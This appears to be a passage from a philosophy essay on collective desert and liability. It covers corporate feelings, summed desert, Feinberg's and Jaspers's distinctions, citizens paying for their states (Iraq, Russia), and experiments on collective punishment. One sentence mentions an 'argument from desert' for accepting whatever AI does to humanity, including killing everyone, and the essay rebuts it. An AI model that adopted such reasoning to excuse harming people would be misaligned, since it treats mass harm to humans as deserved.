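Some philosophers appeal to common sense on this question, and psychologists have tested what people say. In one of a set of experiments that Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published in 2008, participants rated sentences about "Acme Corp." from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8. Saying that the company was upset about a court ruling averaged 5.3, and saying that it was feeling upset averaged 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think a company can regret something but cannot feel regret. Sytsma and Machery describe and criticise the experiments in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*.

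However, the sentences differ in more than the word "feeling", because only two of the four say what the company regrets or is upset about. Later experiments with better-matched sentences did not find the same difference.

Sytsma and Machery also object that companies behave differently from people. Participants may have found it odd to say that Acme feels joy because Acme cannot smile or laugh. To show how much behaviour matters, Sytsma and Machery asked 22 students to rate sentences about what Acme does. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. They also gave 51 students a list of mental states that Knobe and Prinz had used. "Feeling excruciating pain" scored 1.6, but "experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising" scored 4.0, perhaps because advertising is something companies do.

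In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian report that the intuition that groups feel nothing is partly specific to certain cultures. People in Hong Kong differed less in the mental states they ascribed to groups and to individuals than people in the United States did. Common sense is therefore only weak evidence that groups feel nothing, and it is no better evidence that they do feel, since a sentence about a group's feelings can sound natural without being literally true.

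### Harm without feeling

Perhaps a group can suffer a loss without feeling it. A group agent has aims that others can frustrate. For example, a regulator might take away a company's licence, or the victors in a war might forbid a defeated state to keep an army. But frustrating an aim does not always cause harm. Opening a window frustrates a thermostat's aim, in the thin sense in which it has one, without harming the thermostat.

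The most severe penalty is dissolution. Suppose a court dissolves Acme for poisoning the river. The shareholders lose the difference between what the working business was worth and what its equipment sells for at auction. The employees lose their wages until they find other jobs, and the café opposite the plant loses its lunch trade. The managers who approved the production line may have left for other firms years earlier.

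To find out whether Acme itself has also lost something, suppose a wealthy donor makes up for all these losses. Every employee gets an equally good job with the same colleagues, and the shareholders and the café owner are no worse off, but Acme no longer exists. Someone who believes in corporate desert could say that Acme has been punished, because its plans have failed. But it is hard to say for whom this is bad. If Acme had been a 200-year-old orchestra, people might regret its end even if every musician had a new job. That would show that the orchestra was worth keeping, not that it suffered.

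Public condemnation is the penalty groups can most clearly receive. If groups primarily deserve attitudes such as disapproval, as Feinberg thought individuals do, a court can give Acme what it deserves by declaring that it did wrong, whether or not Acme feels anything. This view allows for corporate desert, but condemnation is much milder than what the argument from desert requires, since that argument is about harm.

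Groups can also be victims, so they might be owed compensation. "Groups and Justice" (1977), by the American philosopher George Sher, discusses what groups are owed as a matter of justice. An individual can deserve compensation without being responsible for anything, as the customers with food poisoning showed, so even a group that cannot make decisions might qualify. But compensation is supposed to make its recipient better off, and it is again unclear whether a group itself can be made better off.

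Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, offers a way round this. Lyon agrees that only individuals matter in the end, but argues that changing a group's position in society affects people nobody can yet identify, including some not yet born. For example, when women in some countries won new roles at work in the twentieth century, they changed what was possible for women born later. By this reasoning, a government that has kept a region poor might owe something to the region even if it cannot list the people who will benefit. This is a good reason to direct compensation to a group, but the people in it are still the ones who benefit.

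### A hundred members

When people say that a group deserves to suffer, they may instead mean summed desert, which adds up what each member deserves. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, ten each deserve ten years in prison for a grave crime, and the other ninety are innocent and deserve none. The members deserve 100 years in total, or an average of one year each.

The table compares four ways of treating them. The last column adds up how far each person's sentence is from what that person deserves, counting a year too many the same as a year too few.

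| Who goes to prison | Total years | Average | People who get what they deserve | Total gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Everyone, for one year | 100 | 1 | 0 | 180 |
| Ten innocent people, for ten years each | 100 | 1 | 80 | 200 |
| The ten guilty people, for ten years each | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The total and the average are the same in the last three rows, but only the last row is just. Sending everyone to prison for a year matches the average but gives nobody what they deserve, since the guilty serve nine years too few and the innocent serve one year too many. By this measure, it is worse than punishing nobody. If the guilty all deserve the same sentence, punishing everyone equally can reduce the gap only when more than half of the group is guilty.

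A group's average desert can also be zero even when its members deserve something. For example, ten members might deserve a great harm and ten others an equally great benefit.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives a reason to think the gap of 180 years understates the injustice. In *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic*, he argues that the evil of punishing an innocent person outweighs the good of giving the same punishment to someone who deserves it. The table treats the two kinds of error as equal.

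Hurka also distinguishes two principles of desert. The individualistic principle concerns how close each person, considered separately, is to getting what they deserve. The holistic principle requires that people who did equal wrong receive equal punishment and that those who did worse receive more. Despite its name, the holistic principle is about how punishments are spread among individuals, not about what a group deserves.

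The two principles can conflict. Suppose five of the guilty people serve their ten years and the other five escape punishment. On the individualistic principle, releasing the first five would only make things worse, since they are getting what they deserve. On the holistic principle, releasing them would improve things in one respect, because all ten would then receive the same treatment. Some American opponents of the death penalty reason this way when they argue for abolishing it because courts apply it unequally to black and white murderers. Giving all 100 people a year in prison fails on both principles, because it gives each person the wrong sentence and treats the guilty and the innocent alike.

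Corporate desert would be a further fact that none of these figures includes. Suppose the 100 people own a company in equal shares, and the company itself deserves a $1 million fine for how it operated. Nobody could calculate that fine from the prison sentences its members deserve. The company might deserve it even if none of them deserved prison, and a crowd of 100 people with the same ten criminals in it would deserve no fine. But paying the fine would cost each owner $10,000, including the ninety who did nothing wrong.

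## Making members bear what their group deserves

In Genesis 18, God tells Abraham that he is going to find out whether Sodom is as wicked as people say. Abraham asks whether God would destroy the righteous along with the wicked. God replies that if fifty righteous people live there, he will spare the whole city for their sake. Abraham then asks about forty-five, forty, thirty, twenty and ten, and God agrees each time.

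Abraham objects that destroying Sodom could kill people who do not deserve to die, though he never denies that the city is wicked. The same objection applies to the third premise of the argument from desert, that it is permissible to make humanity's members bear the harm humanity deserves. Even if a group deserves something terrible, we need a further argument to justify doing it to a particular member.

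Abraham stops bargaining at ten righteous people, but nine would be just as innocent. In the next chapter, angels lead Abraham's nephew Lot, his wife and his two daughters out of Sodom before fire destroys it. Getting innocent people out is a better solution than letting their number decide the city's fate, though it requires knowing who they are. The story doesn't mention the city's infants, who could not have done anything wicked.

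In the sixth century BCE, Judean exiles in Babylon had a proverb that when parents eat sour grapes, their children's teeth ache. They meant that they were suffering for their ancestors' sins. In chapter 18 of the Book of Ezekiel, the prophet rejects the proverb with the example of a just man, his violent son and his just grandson. The son will die for what he did, but the grandson will live.

Other parts of the Bible conflict with this view. In Exodus 20, God punishes children for their parents' sins down to the third and fourth generation. Three chapters after rejecting the proverb, Ezekiel himself reports God's threat to kill both the righteous and the wicked in Israel.

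### Feinberg's four arrangements

In "Collective Responsibility" (1968), Feinberg described four arrangements under which a whole group can be liable for a harm. The arrangements differ in who is at fault, and so in whether the members deserve what they have to bear.

In the first, all the members are liable although only some are at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Navy, where a whole crew may lose its shore leave because several sailors misbehaved. The other sailors don't deserve to stay on board, so at most they are liable.

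According to McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, Feinberg thought this kind of liability required solidarity among the members, prior notice of the rule, and some opportunity for control. A ship's crew may well have solidarity, and the captain can announce the rule in advance. The control condition is harder to meet, because a sailor asleep on board cannot stop a fight in a bar.

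Some clans in Afghanistan and Pakistan accept punishment as a group for one member's crime, in places where people depend on one another to survive. An adult who accepts the clan's rules may have no complaint when everyone is punished for a cousin's crime, but a small child has not accepted those rules. The encyclopedia therefore goes too far in concluding that favoring individual liability is a matter of preference, not of moral superiority.

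In the second arrangement, every member has the same fault but only one causes harm. Suppose many people drive home drunk and one of them hits a pedestrian. All the drivers deserve blame for taking the risk, and Feinberg thought the unlucky one was not necessarily more at fault than the rest. If a state made all drunk drivers contribute to the pedestrian's hospital bill, the others would be paying for an injury they did not cause. They might be liable for it, but the penalty they deserve is for drunk driving.

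The third arrangement covers groups in which every member's fault contributes to the harm. When a mob loots a shop, some people break the windows, some carry off the goods and some keep watch. All of them deserve a penalty for the looting. Feinberg thought each member's responsibility should depend on how much they contributed. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that each is fully responsible. If several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a car, he argues, they cannot reduce their own responsibility by getting more people to help push. On either view, this is summed desert, because each looter deserves a penalty for what they did themselves.

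In the fourth, the group is at fault but its members are not. In Feinberg's example, the outlaw Jesse James single-handedly holds up a train carriage full of passengers. They could overpower him if they all rushed at him, though he might shoot one or two of them first, but nobody moves. No passenger is to blame, because nobody has a duty to be a hero, yet Feinberg thought the passengers as a group could still be at fault. If so, any desert here is corporate, and a passenger who had to help pay for the losses would at most be liable.

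So the looting case is the only one in which all the members deserve a penalty for the harm itself. Held points out that when an organised group is to blame, that does not settle whether any particular member is. French warns, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that this does not clear the members either, so someone has to look at what each of them did.

### Germany after 1945

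In the summer of 1945, posters with pictures from the Belsen concentration camp went up in German towns, telling viewers that they were guilty. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had removed from his university post, thought Germans needed to know exactly what they were accused of. In *The Question of German Guilt* (1946), he distinguished four kinds of guilt.

| Kind of guilt | What makes someone guilty | Who judges | What follows |
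|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking a clear law | A court | Punishment |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victor | Reparations and loss of political power or rights |
| Moral | One's own acts, even under orders | One's conscience, in conversation with close friends | Penance and renewal |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do everything possible to prevent a crime, especially one committed in one's presence | God | Humility and a changed view of oneself |

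Jaspers thought that only political guilt applied to all German citizens, including those who had opposed Hitler. Despite its name, political guilt is a form of liability. A German who had hidden a Jewish family would still have to help pay reparations, but would not deserve punishment. Jaspers considered it nonsense to accuse a whole people of a crime or of moral guilt. He compared such accusations to the ancient claim that "the Jews" were guilty of the Crucifixion, when only a particular group had been involved.

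The weakest part of this account is that the victor decides what political guilt requires. This realistically describes what happens after a war, but winning doesn't make the victor's demands just. Jaspers acknowledged that victors might deport or even exterminate the defeated, and he hoped that prudence, law and mercy would restrain them. A theory of fair liability would have to include limits on what victors may do.

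Metaphysical guilt reaches much further. Larry May and others have developed it into the idea of "moral taint", that a community's wrongdoing can taint members who took no part in it. Critics object that this breaks the link between responsibility and control, especially when people cannot choose whether to belong. Jaspers held that only God could judge metaphysical guilt, so even if he was right about it, it cannot justify penalties people impose on one another.

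The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had been Jaspers's student, agreed that guilt is personal. In her own "Collective Responsibility", a reply to Feinberg published in 1987, she argued that the cry "We are all guilty" had helped those who really were guilty escape blame: "Where all are guilty, nobody is." But she thought people could be responsible for things they had not done, because they belonged to a political community that did them. They could end this responsibility only by leaving the community. Arendt thought refugees and stateless people were free of it, since they belonged to no community.

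The distinction can also serve as an excuse. The historian Felix Lieb finds that Jaspers's book received little attention after the war, and that Germans welcomed it less as a reason to admit their own guilt than as a way to deflect the charge of collective guilt. This misuse does not show that Jaspers was wrong to draw the distinction.

### Citizens who pay for their states

Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and then spent almost 31 years paying compensation. Saddam Hussein's regime fell in 2003, but Iraq kept paying, with oil revenue it could have spent on schools and hospitals. Many of the Iraqis who bore the cost were born after the invasion.

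In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, the political theorist Avia Pasternak (2021) gives a detailed defence of making citizens share such costs. Pasternak starts from the idea that people who act together share the benefits, and so should also share the work of putting right any harm. This includes members who disagreed with a decision but kept playing their part. Pasternak argues that most citizens of a democracy support the state by paying taxes, obeying the law and taking part in elections, and so are part of the "we" that carries out its policies, even if they had no influence on a particular one. David Miller takes a similar view of nations.

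On this account, citizens don't have to deserve the cost. Pasternak thinks that charging people according to their blame would be best but is almost never practical. For example, there may be too few blameworthy people to cover the full cost. Her book *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) offers other grounds, which the philosopher Stephanie Collins sets out in a review. If a country grew rich from forced labour, the people who benefited should pay. If the wrong was very serious and the residents are rich, they can share the cost because they can afford it. A special tie between the residents and the victims may also be a reason for everyone to contribute.

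If none of these grounds applies, Pasternak argues that the cost should be shared equally among what she calls genuinely intentional citizens. These are citizens who knowingly take part in the state, and not just because stopping would be too burdensome.

People may therefore have to pay for policies they actively opposed. Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, gives the example of Spain in 2003, when more than 90% of Spaniards polled rejected their government's decision to join the war against Iraq. On Pasternak's account, the state could still charge them for the damage. Schwenkenbecher thinks one strength of the account is that it explains why people cannot opt out of responsibility just by disagreeing.

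She is more worried that it exempts the wrong people. Career criminals and corrupt politicians who exploit the state may have no intention of supporting it, so they would not count as intentional citizens and would not have to pay, while a law-abiding protester would. Pasternak could reply that corrupt politicians should pay because they are to blame or profited. But this works only if the state can identify them, and she says charging people according to blame or benefit is rarely practical.

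Pasternak compares acting together to a gamble, in which people give up some control and agree to share the result. Collins questions whether people who act together accept whatever the group does, because they usually join others to gain control over an outcome they could not achieve alone. She also doubts that surveys of how attached people feel to their country can show that they are genuinely intentional citizens, since some might leave if it were easier. Pasternak recognises that many members of minorities, such as Catalans and African Americans, may not be such citizens. Making them pay an equal share would infringe their rights, though she thinks a state can sometimes justify this.

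A cost meant to be shared equally may still fall unequally. Collins points out that if a state pays for its wrongs by cutting public services, the people who rely on those services lose most. They include children, who are too young to take part in the state in Pasternak's sense. The victims may also have to pay. If the United States paid reparations for slavery out of general taxation, some of the money would come from descendants of the people it had enslaved.

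In *Not in their name*, Lawford-Smith (2019) argues that ordinary citizens are not to blame for what their states do, but that people in public service are. On this view, people outraged when the US government separated migrant children from their parents in 2018 could rightly blame those who worked for the state but not ordinary Americans. This distinction seems too sharp, because a park ranger employed by the federal government may have had no more to do with the policy than a taxpayer did.

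The two theories are compatible, since Lawford-Smith asks who is to blame and Pasternak asks who should pay. An American taxpayer might not be to blame for the separations but still have a duty to help pay for the children's therapy. If both philosophers are right, ordinary citizens can be liable for what their state does without deserving to suffer for it.

McGary's test gives more weight to dissent. He considers unjust practices such as blockbusting, in which an estate agent would sell a house in an all-white American neighbourhood cheaply to a Black family. The agent expected white families to move away, and could then sell their homes to Black buyers at a large profit. McGary holds that people can be morally liable for a practice they took no part in if they knew or should have known about it and either identify with those who engage in it or fail to dissociate themselves from it. They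 might dissociate themselves by speaking out, refusing to profit or taking political action. He expects more from people with power and less from people who would be in danger if they did these things.

McGary's test comes closer to desert than Pasternak's account, because failing to dissociate oneself from an injustice can be a fault. But it does not apply to small children, and it may be too strict on people who merely feel close to a group, such as someone who is fond of their home town but dislikes how some of its residents behave.

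Some arguments for sharing costs are forward-looking. *How Should Citizens' Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?* considers who can compensate the victims, and whether the prospect of paying gives citizens a reason to keep their state in check. The second argument is much weaker in a dictatorship, where citizens may be unable to restrain the government.

All these theories are harder to apply to groups that people cannot choose to join or leave. Jan Narveson distinguishes groups by whether entry and exit are voluntary, and holds that members' responsibility shrinks or disappears when neither is voluntary. Most people are born into their nationality, but some can emigrate. People have no choice about entering or leaving the human species.

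A duty to share a cost also can't justify every kind of harm. Pasternak's argument might give a Spanish pacifist a duty to pay slightly more tax to help rebuild Iraq, but it wouldn't permit anyone to bomb the pacifist's house. The argument from desert is for accepting whatever AI does to humanity, which could include killing everyone, and a duty to help pay compensation does not come close to supporting that.

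### Russian citizens since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many writers asked what ordinary Russians were responsible for. Neier (2022), a co-founder of Human Rights Watch, argued that only people who attacked civilians or commanded such attacks deserved criminal punishment. But he thought the great majority of Russians shared political responsibility, because they had allowed Vladimir Putin to consolidate power over 22 years. He concluded that sanctions were merited, even though they would hurt ordinary Russians and were unlikely to make Putin and his inner circle poorer.

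Other writers have drawn similar distinctions. Kranz (2022), in *Russian Crimes in Ukraine*, holds that guilt must be individual but that political, moral and historical responsibility falls on the whole nation. Iashchenko and Balynska (2022), in *Guilt and responsibility of Russian citizens for aggression against Ukraine*, use Jaspers's work to argue that Russian citizens bear collective responsibility.

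Neier's reason does not apply equally to all Russians. Someone who was 25 at the time of the invasion was about three when Putin first became president, and could hardly have stopped him from consolidating power. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2022) adds that Russia is a tyranny whose citizens have no effective means of restraining their government, and that many of "the Russian people" are children. It suggests that ordinary Russians may be among the regime's victims, but also allows that some may feel responsible and want to resist.

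Pasternak's theory also counts against making all Russians pay. She thinks an undemocratic state's costs can be split equally among its citizens, on the grounds that they are intentional citizens, only if they participate a great deal, face little repression and have good information. Within two weeks of the invasion, Russia made spreading "false information" about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. For repressive states, Pasternak recommends finding ways to take money from the people in control.

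PostPravda.info's *Personal and Collective Responsibility for Russia's War Against Ukraine* (2026) defends the broader view that the whole state system is waging the war, and that this system includes all citizens, even those who oppose it. It also argues that citizens' shame at crimes committed in their name leads them to recognise their collective responsibility. But a political prisoner is also part of the state system, in the sense of being under its control. And people can be ashamed of something they could not have prevented, as parents sometimes are when an adult child commits a crime.

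*On the distorted structure of Russian guilt* (2022) describes Russians who oppose the war in Ukraine and accept that the world rightly hates Russians, but who also say of the war, "Not in my name!" Taken literally, these positions are hard to combine. Arendt's distinction between guilt and responsibility may help, since a person can deny being guilty of the war and still take responsibility for helping its victims.

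The Russian philosopher Mariya Sekatskaya, as summarised by Window on Eurasia (2023), gives a more graduated answer. She thinks Putin clearly bears moral responsibility for the war, other Russians bear more or less of it, and the very young bear none. She adds that the war would not have begun, or would have ended, if Russians as a collective had acted differently. This is probably true, just as the train passengers could have stopped Jesse James by acting together, but in neither case does it show that any one person should have gone first.

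Sanctions may be justified whether or not the people they harm deserve it. A ban on selling electronic components to Russia can make it harder for the country to build missiles, and so protect people in Ukraine. If ordinary Russians lose their jobs as a result, the justification is that the ban saves lives, not that they deserve to be unemployed.

### The ban on collective penalties

Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids punishing protected persons for offences they did not personally commit. Protected persons are mainly civilians under the control of an enemy or occupying power. The article bans "collective penalties" and reprisals against protected persons and their property.

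An earlier rule, in the Hague Regulations of 1907, was weaker. It banned general penalties for the acts of individuals unless the population was jointly responsible, so an occupier could justify a penalty by claiming joint responsibility. After Czechoslovak agents fatally wounded the senior Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, German forces collectively punished the village of Lidice. They destroyed it, shot its men and sent most of its women to a concentration camp.

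In a 1958 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross said the main reason for the rule was that criminal responsibility is personal, while collective penalties punish the guilty and the innocent alike. It added that such penalties had failed in practice because their cruelty strengthened people's will to resist. The first reason would apply even if collective penalties worked.

The ban covers more than court sentences, and people dispute what counts as a penalty. Israel has demolished the homes of Palestinian attackers' families. Its Supreme Court has accepted this as a way to deter attacks, but human rights organisations call it collective punishment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the practice as a tactic of war relying on the same principle as vicarious punishment, rather than as vicarious punishment itself.

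Article 33 does not prevent a state from paying reparations out of taxes. Taxpayers who opposed the war bear part of the cost, but nobody is punishing them for an offence.

### Why people support collective punishment

Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, tested whether people's willingness to punish a whole group for what a few members did depends on how unified the group looks. Psychologists call this quality entitativity. In their first experiment, participants read about teenagers at a summer camp. In one version, two unidentified members of a group of strangers vandalised a nearby village and stole from a shop. In another, the vandals belonged to a group of friends from the same sports team. Other participants read about a single known vandal.

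In the second experiment, an actor in a laboratory made a rude gesture behind the experimenter's back. He was either alone or with two other actors, who did not react. When all three were present, they either behaved like strangers or wore matching hockey sweaters and greeted each other as friends. In the third experiment, a student put plagiarised text into a group essay. The table gives the average support for punishment on a scale from 1 to 7.

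| Experiment | Participants | Individual wrongdoer | Loose group | Close-knit group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism near a camp | 203 | 5.57 | 4.20 | 4.78 |
| Rude gesture | 62 | 2.52 | 1.71 | 2.46 |
| Plagiarised essay | 209 | Not tested | 4.33 | 4.78 |

In all three experiments, people were more willing to punish the close-knit group. The differences ranged from about half to three-quarters of a point, and the difference in the small laboratory experiment was right on the threshold of statistical significance.

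These results are a reason to distrust the feeling that a whole group deserves punishment, because wearing matching sweaters doesn't make anyone guilty of a friend's rude gesture. Pereira and van Prooijen also point out that people tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own, which may make them more willing to punish outsiders collectively, whether or not those outsiders are responsible.

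But the experiments do not prove that such judgements are always wrong. Some participants may have suspected that the friends at the camp knew who the vandals were and were protecting them, in which case the friends would be at fault too. All the students had signed the plagiarised essay, so a participant could reasonably think that each should have checked it. Explaining why people believe something also cannot settle whether it is true.

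The participants in these experiments were outsiders with nothing to avenge. In 2006, the psychologist Brian Lickel and colleagues published a theory of "vicarious retribution", in which someone avenges a member of their own group by attacking a member of the offender's group who had no part in the original harm. For example, after a fight between two football fans, a friend of the loser might attack a stranger in the other team's colours. Lickel and colleagues proposed that people are more likely to do this when they identify strongly with their own group and see the other as a single unit. This would explain why the attacker sees the stranger as a suitable target, even though the stranger had no part in the fight.

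Guilty people can also receive less punishment when they act in a group. In an experiment with 1,002 participants, *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (2022) found that people assigned less punishment to individuals who caused a death together than to those who did so alone. This was true of both intentional and accidental deaths, but not of failed attempts. In two further experiments, with 752 and 479 participants, the effect was much smaller for acts without a victim, such as a group eating a dead person's flesh. The paper's explanation is that people see each member of a group as less of a cause of the harm.

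So belonging to a group may expose innocent people to punishment and lighten the punishment of the guilty. Both errors occur when everyone in the group of 100 serves the average sentence. Zimmerman would say the second error is the same mistake as thinking that each person pushing the boulder is less responsible because others are pushing too.

People may also support collective punishment because they expect it to improve behaviour. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, tested this with a game in which groups of three played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to invest in a shared project. A computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group. Under individual sanctions, anyone who had invested 10 tokens or fewer lost 7 tokens. Under collective sanctions, all three players earned less if any of them had invested that little.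 Some groups could also fine their own members.

Overall, the collective sanctions did not increase cooperation. Groups that could fine their members cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones. Most participants said afterwards that collective sanctions were unfair, which Chapkovski thinks explains why the sanctions failed. The one result in their favour was that players caught by the computer tended to invest more afterwards under collective sanctions, at least for a while, but less under individual ones. The players did not know who else was in their group, so the experiment is weaker evidence about close-knit groups, which are the ones people are most willing to punish as a whole.

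## When a nation must bear the results of its decisions

Citizens sometimes have to pay for what their state does to foreigners, as Iraqis did after the invasion of Kuwait. They also have to live with the effects of their country's decisions at home. The saying "Every nation has the government it deserves" suggests that they deserve these effects.

The saying comes from a letter that the diplomat and writer Joseph de Maistre wrote in French in August 1811. Barry Popik's *The people get the government they deserve* cites the Yale Book of Quotations, which dates the letter to 13 August. Citas.in's *Frases de Joseph De Maistre* dates it to 27 August and gives its subject as Russia's new constitutional laws.

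People now quote the saying mostly about voters, but de Maistre cannot have had voters in mind, because Russia was an absolute monarchy and he did not believe that a people could design its own government. In a passage quoted on Quotewise, he wrote that "the mass of the people counts for nothing in every political creation". His *Considerations on France* (1797) held that every nation, like every individual, has a mission to fulfil. He saw the French Revolution as punishment for France's abuse of its mission.

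People today use the saying to make a claim about either fault or consequences. Suppose voters elect a party that promises to halve the road budget, and the roads fill with potholes. Someone who says the voters deserve the potholes may mean that they were selfish or foolish, so it is fitting that they suffer. Or the speaker may mean only that the voters made the decision, so they should pay for the repairs rather than the country next door.

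A nation may have to bear the results of a decision even if it wasn't at fault in making it. Perhaps the voters wanted the money for hospitals, which was reasonable, and an unusually hard winter then broke up the roads. They did nothing wrong, but they still can't expect their neighbours to pay for the repairs.

### Responsibility without blame

The British political theorist David Miller defends a version of the claim about consequences, mainly in his book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). Under what he calls outcome responsibility, the gains and losses of a choice belong to whoever made it, whether or not they were morally at fault. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, quotes Miller's example of a driver who damages someone's car while rushing a patient to hospital. The driver may owe the car's owner compensation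 even though he may have acted admirably.

Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, gives another example, of a polluter who pours waste into a river when nobody has reason to think it harmful. The waste later turns out to have done lasting damage. The polluter is not to blame but normally has to clean up the river or compensate the victims. Miller allows exceptions, such as when the waste caused the damage only very indirectly.

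Miller's wording differs for gains and losses. He says that someone who works hard in a team that produces something good deserves a share of it. If the team harms other people, he says only that its members "can properly be made to pay compensation", which is a claim about liability rather than desert.

Miller's other kind of responsibility is remedial, meaning a responsibility to put a bad situation right. According to Akhtar's review, *National Responsibility and Global Justice by David Miller* (2009), this can fall on those who caused the problem, benefited from it, are able to help, or belong to the same community as the victims. For example, if a river floods a village, the nearest town with boats may have to rescue people even though it did not cause the flood.

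The two kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. A nation may be outcome responsible for ruining its own harvest, while a richer neighbour is the only one able to feed it. Miller thinks poverty itself can give rich countries a duty to help. According to *Social liberal or cosmopolitan?* (2009), his view implies that justice requires the help if the poor do not deserve their poverty and nobody else is responsible for it. Otherwise, the help is humanitarian.

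*Critical Notice* (Tan, 2001) explains why it matters whether a transfer is called humanitarian aid or justice. A country that gives humanitarian aid is giving away its own money and may attach conditions. If justice requires the transfer, the money already belongs to the recipients, so the donor has much less right to set terms.

### A mob and a firm

Miller uses two models to explain how members share responsibility for what their group does. He introduces one of them, the like-minded group, with the example of a mob that rampages through a neighbourhood. Some people loot shops, some shout threats, and others run alongside and urge them on. Miller thinks they should all share the cost of repairs equally, at least to begin with, because each contributed to an activity that was certain to cause damage and it may be impossible to work out each person's exact share.

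He extends this model to white people in the American South after the Civil War. Following Feinberg, he argues that by taking part in their community they helped sustain a climate of opinion in which racist violence took place, even if they spoke out against the violence.

The cooperative practice model starts with a firm that its employees control. Its manufacturing process puts chemicals into a river, and the majority votes against switching to a cleaner but more expensive one. Miller argues that the employees who lost the vote must share the cost of cleaning up, because they receive an income from the firm and had a fair chance to influence its decision. He does not think it would generally be right to blame or punish them.

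Steinhoff rejects both models because he thinks responsibility is always individual. He answers the claim about the mob by imagining that one of two identical twins has committed a murder and nobody can find out which. Punishing both would be absurd. This is a good objection to collective punishment, but it is weaker against sharing the cost of repairs, since everyone in the mob did something to help, while one of the twins did nothing.

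His objection to the claim about the South is stronger. Suppose a man joins a civil rights protest, knowing that such protests may provoke the Ku Klux Klan, and the Klan murders another protester. He helped create the climate in which the murder happened, but he doesn't owe anyone compensation for it.

Steinhoff also gives counterexamples to the cooperative practice model. A taxi passenger who directs the driver benefits from the trip and can influence the route, but does not have to pay if the driver hits a pedestrian. A club member who has repeatedly voted to expel a violent man does not have to pay for that man's next bar fight.

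These cases show that benefiting from a practice and having a say in it are not enough to make someone liable for its costs. But Miller could limit the model to costs that result from what the group decided to do. The outvoted employees would still be liable because the firm chose the process that pollutes the river, but the outvoted club member would not be, since the club never chose to start a fight.

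Miller thinks both models apply to nations, whose members share a public culture that includes ideas about how to run their collective life. Ulaş (2011) disagrees in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*. As a group gets larger, like-mindedness becomes too vague to explain what its members do. A nation also differs from an employee-led business in several ways, including that a job is usually much easier to leave than a country. The business is still the more useful comparison for a democracy, where people also vote on what to do and share the benefits.

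### Rawls's two countries

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagines two countries with equal wealth and populations of the same size, both with liberal or at least decent governments. One decides to industrialise and save more. The other is content and prefers a more pastoral and leisurely society. Some decades later, the industrial country is twice as rich. Rawls concludes that it should not pay a tax to the pastoral country.

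Suppose the average income in both countries was $20,000 and has since risen to $40,000 in the industrial one. To equalize their incomes, the industrial country would have to give the pastoral one $10,000 per person every year, leaving both at $30,000. It would lose half of what it gained by working and saving, while the pastoral country would keep its leisure and have 50% more income. The payments would continue for as long as the industrial country earned more.

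Rawls accepts a more limited duty of assistance. Well-ordered societies must help those that lack the means to set up just or decent institutions, but the duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still relatively poor.

Rawls adds a second pair of countries. Both start with high population growth and give women equal justice. In one, women flourish in politics and the economy, population growth falls to zero, and the country becomes twice as rich as the other. In the other, women freely hold religious and social values that keep growth high. Rawls again sees no case for a tax, but he assumes neither religion nor social position coerces the women.

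None of this implies that the pastoral people deserve to be poorer, because choosing a quiet life is not an offence. Tan reads Rawls as objecting that prudent societies would have to compensate careless ones, but the pastoral country hasn't been careless. It has the way of life it wanted, and a lower income as a result. That is a convincing reason to leave the difference in income alone, provided that the people living on the lower income are the ones who made the choice.

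### A dictator, a dead generation and a minority

Rawls stipulates that both peoples are "free and responsible, and able to make their own decisions". The case looks different when the peoples less clearly fit that description.

Suppose the pastoral country stayed pastoral because a dictator feared that factory workers would organise against him. Tan points out that people in undemocratic societies probably had no chance to consent to their country's policies, so their disadvantage is due more to circumstance than to choice. Miller recognises that an undemocratic state's actions cannot be attributed to the popular will, and he suggests looking at the nation instead. This doesn't help much here, because the dictator kept the factories out, not the people's shared culture.

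Rawls has a better answer in many such cases. If the dictatorship lacks decent institutions, the duty of assistance still applies, though he warns that money alone will not correct political injustice. He cites Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in which food production had not fallen enough to cause famine under a decent government. But Rawls also counts some undemocratic societies as decent if they respect human rights and consult their people, and Tan's objection still applies to those societies.

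Now suppose the pastoral people made their choice freely eighty years ago, and all the voters have since died. The political theorist Charles Beitz compares people in this position to children who suffer because of their parents' poor choices. Nobody would say the children are responsible for their condition.

Beitz's comparison also raises a problem for Rawls's original example, in which decades pass before one country is twice as rich. If that takes forty years and the voting age is 18, nobody under 58 voted in the original decision. Older members of that group may have had chances to reverse it, but a six-year-old has had none. The young people of the industrial country did not do the early saving either, so they did not earn what their grandparents built, though they may be entitled to it.

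Miller (2005) replies in *Against global egalitarianism* that a systematic attempt to give everyone in the world equal opportunities would leave no room for national self-determination. If other countries always made up the difference, a country's decision about how much to save would hardly matter. This is a serious objection to complete equality, but it does not rule out smaller transfers, such as helping to pay for the pastoral country's schools.

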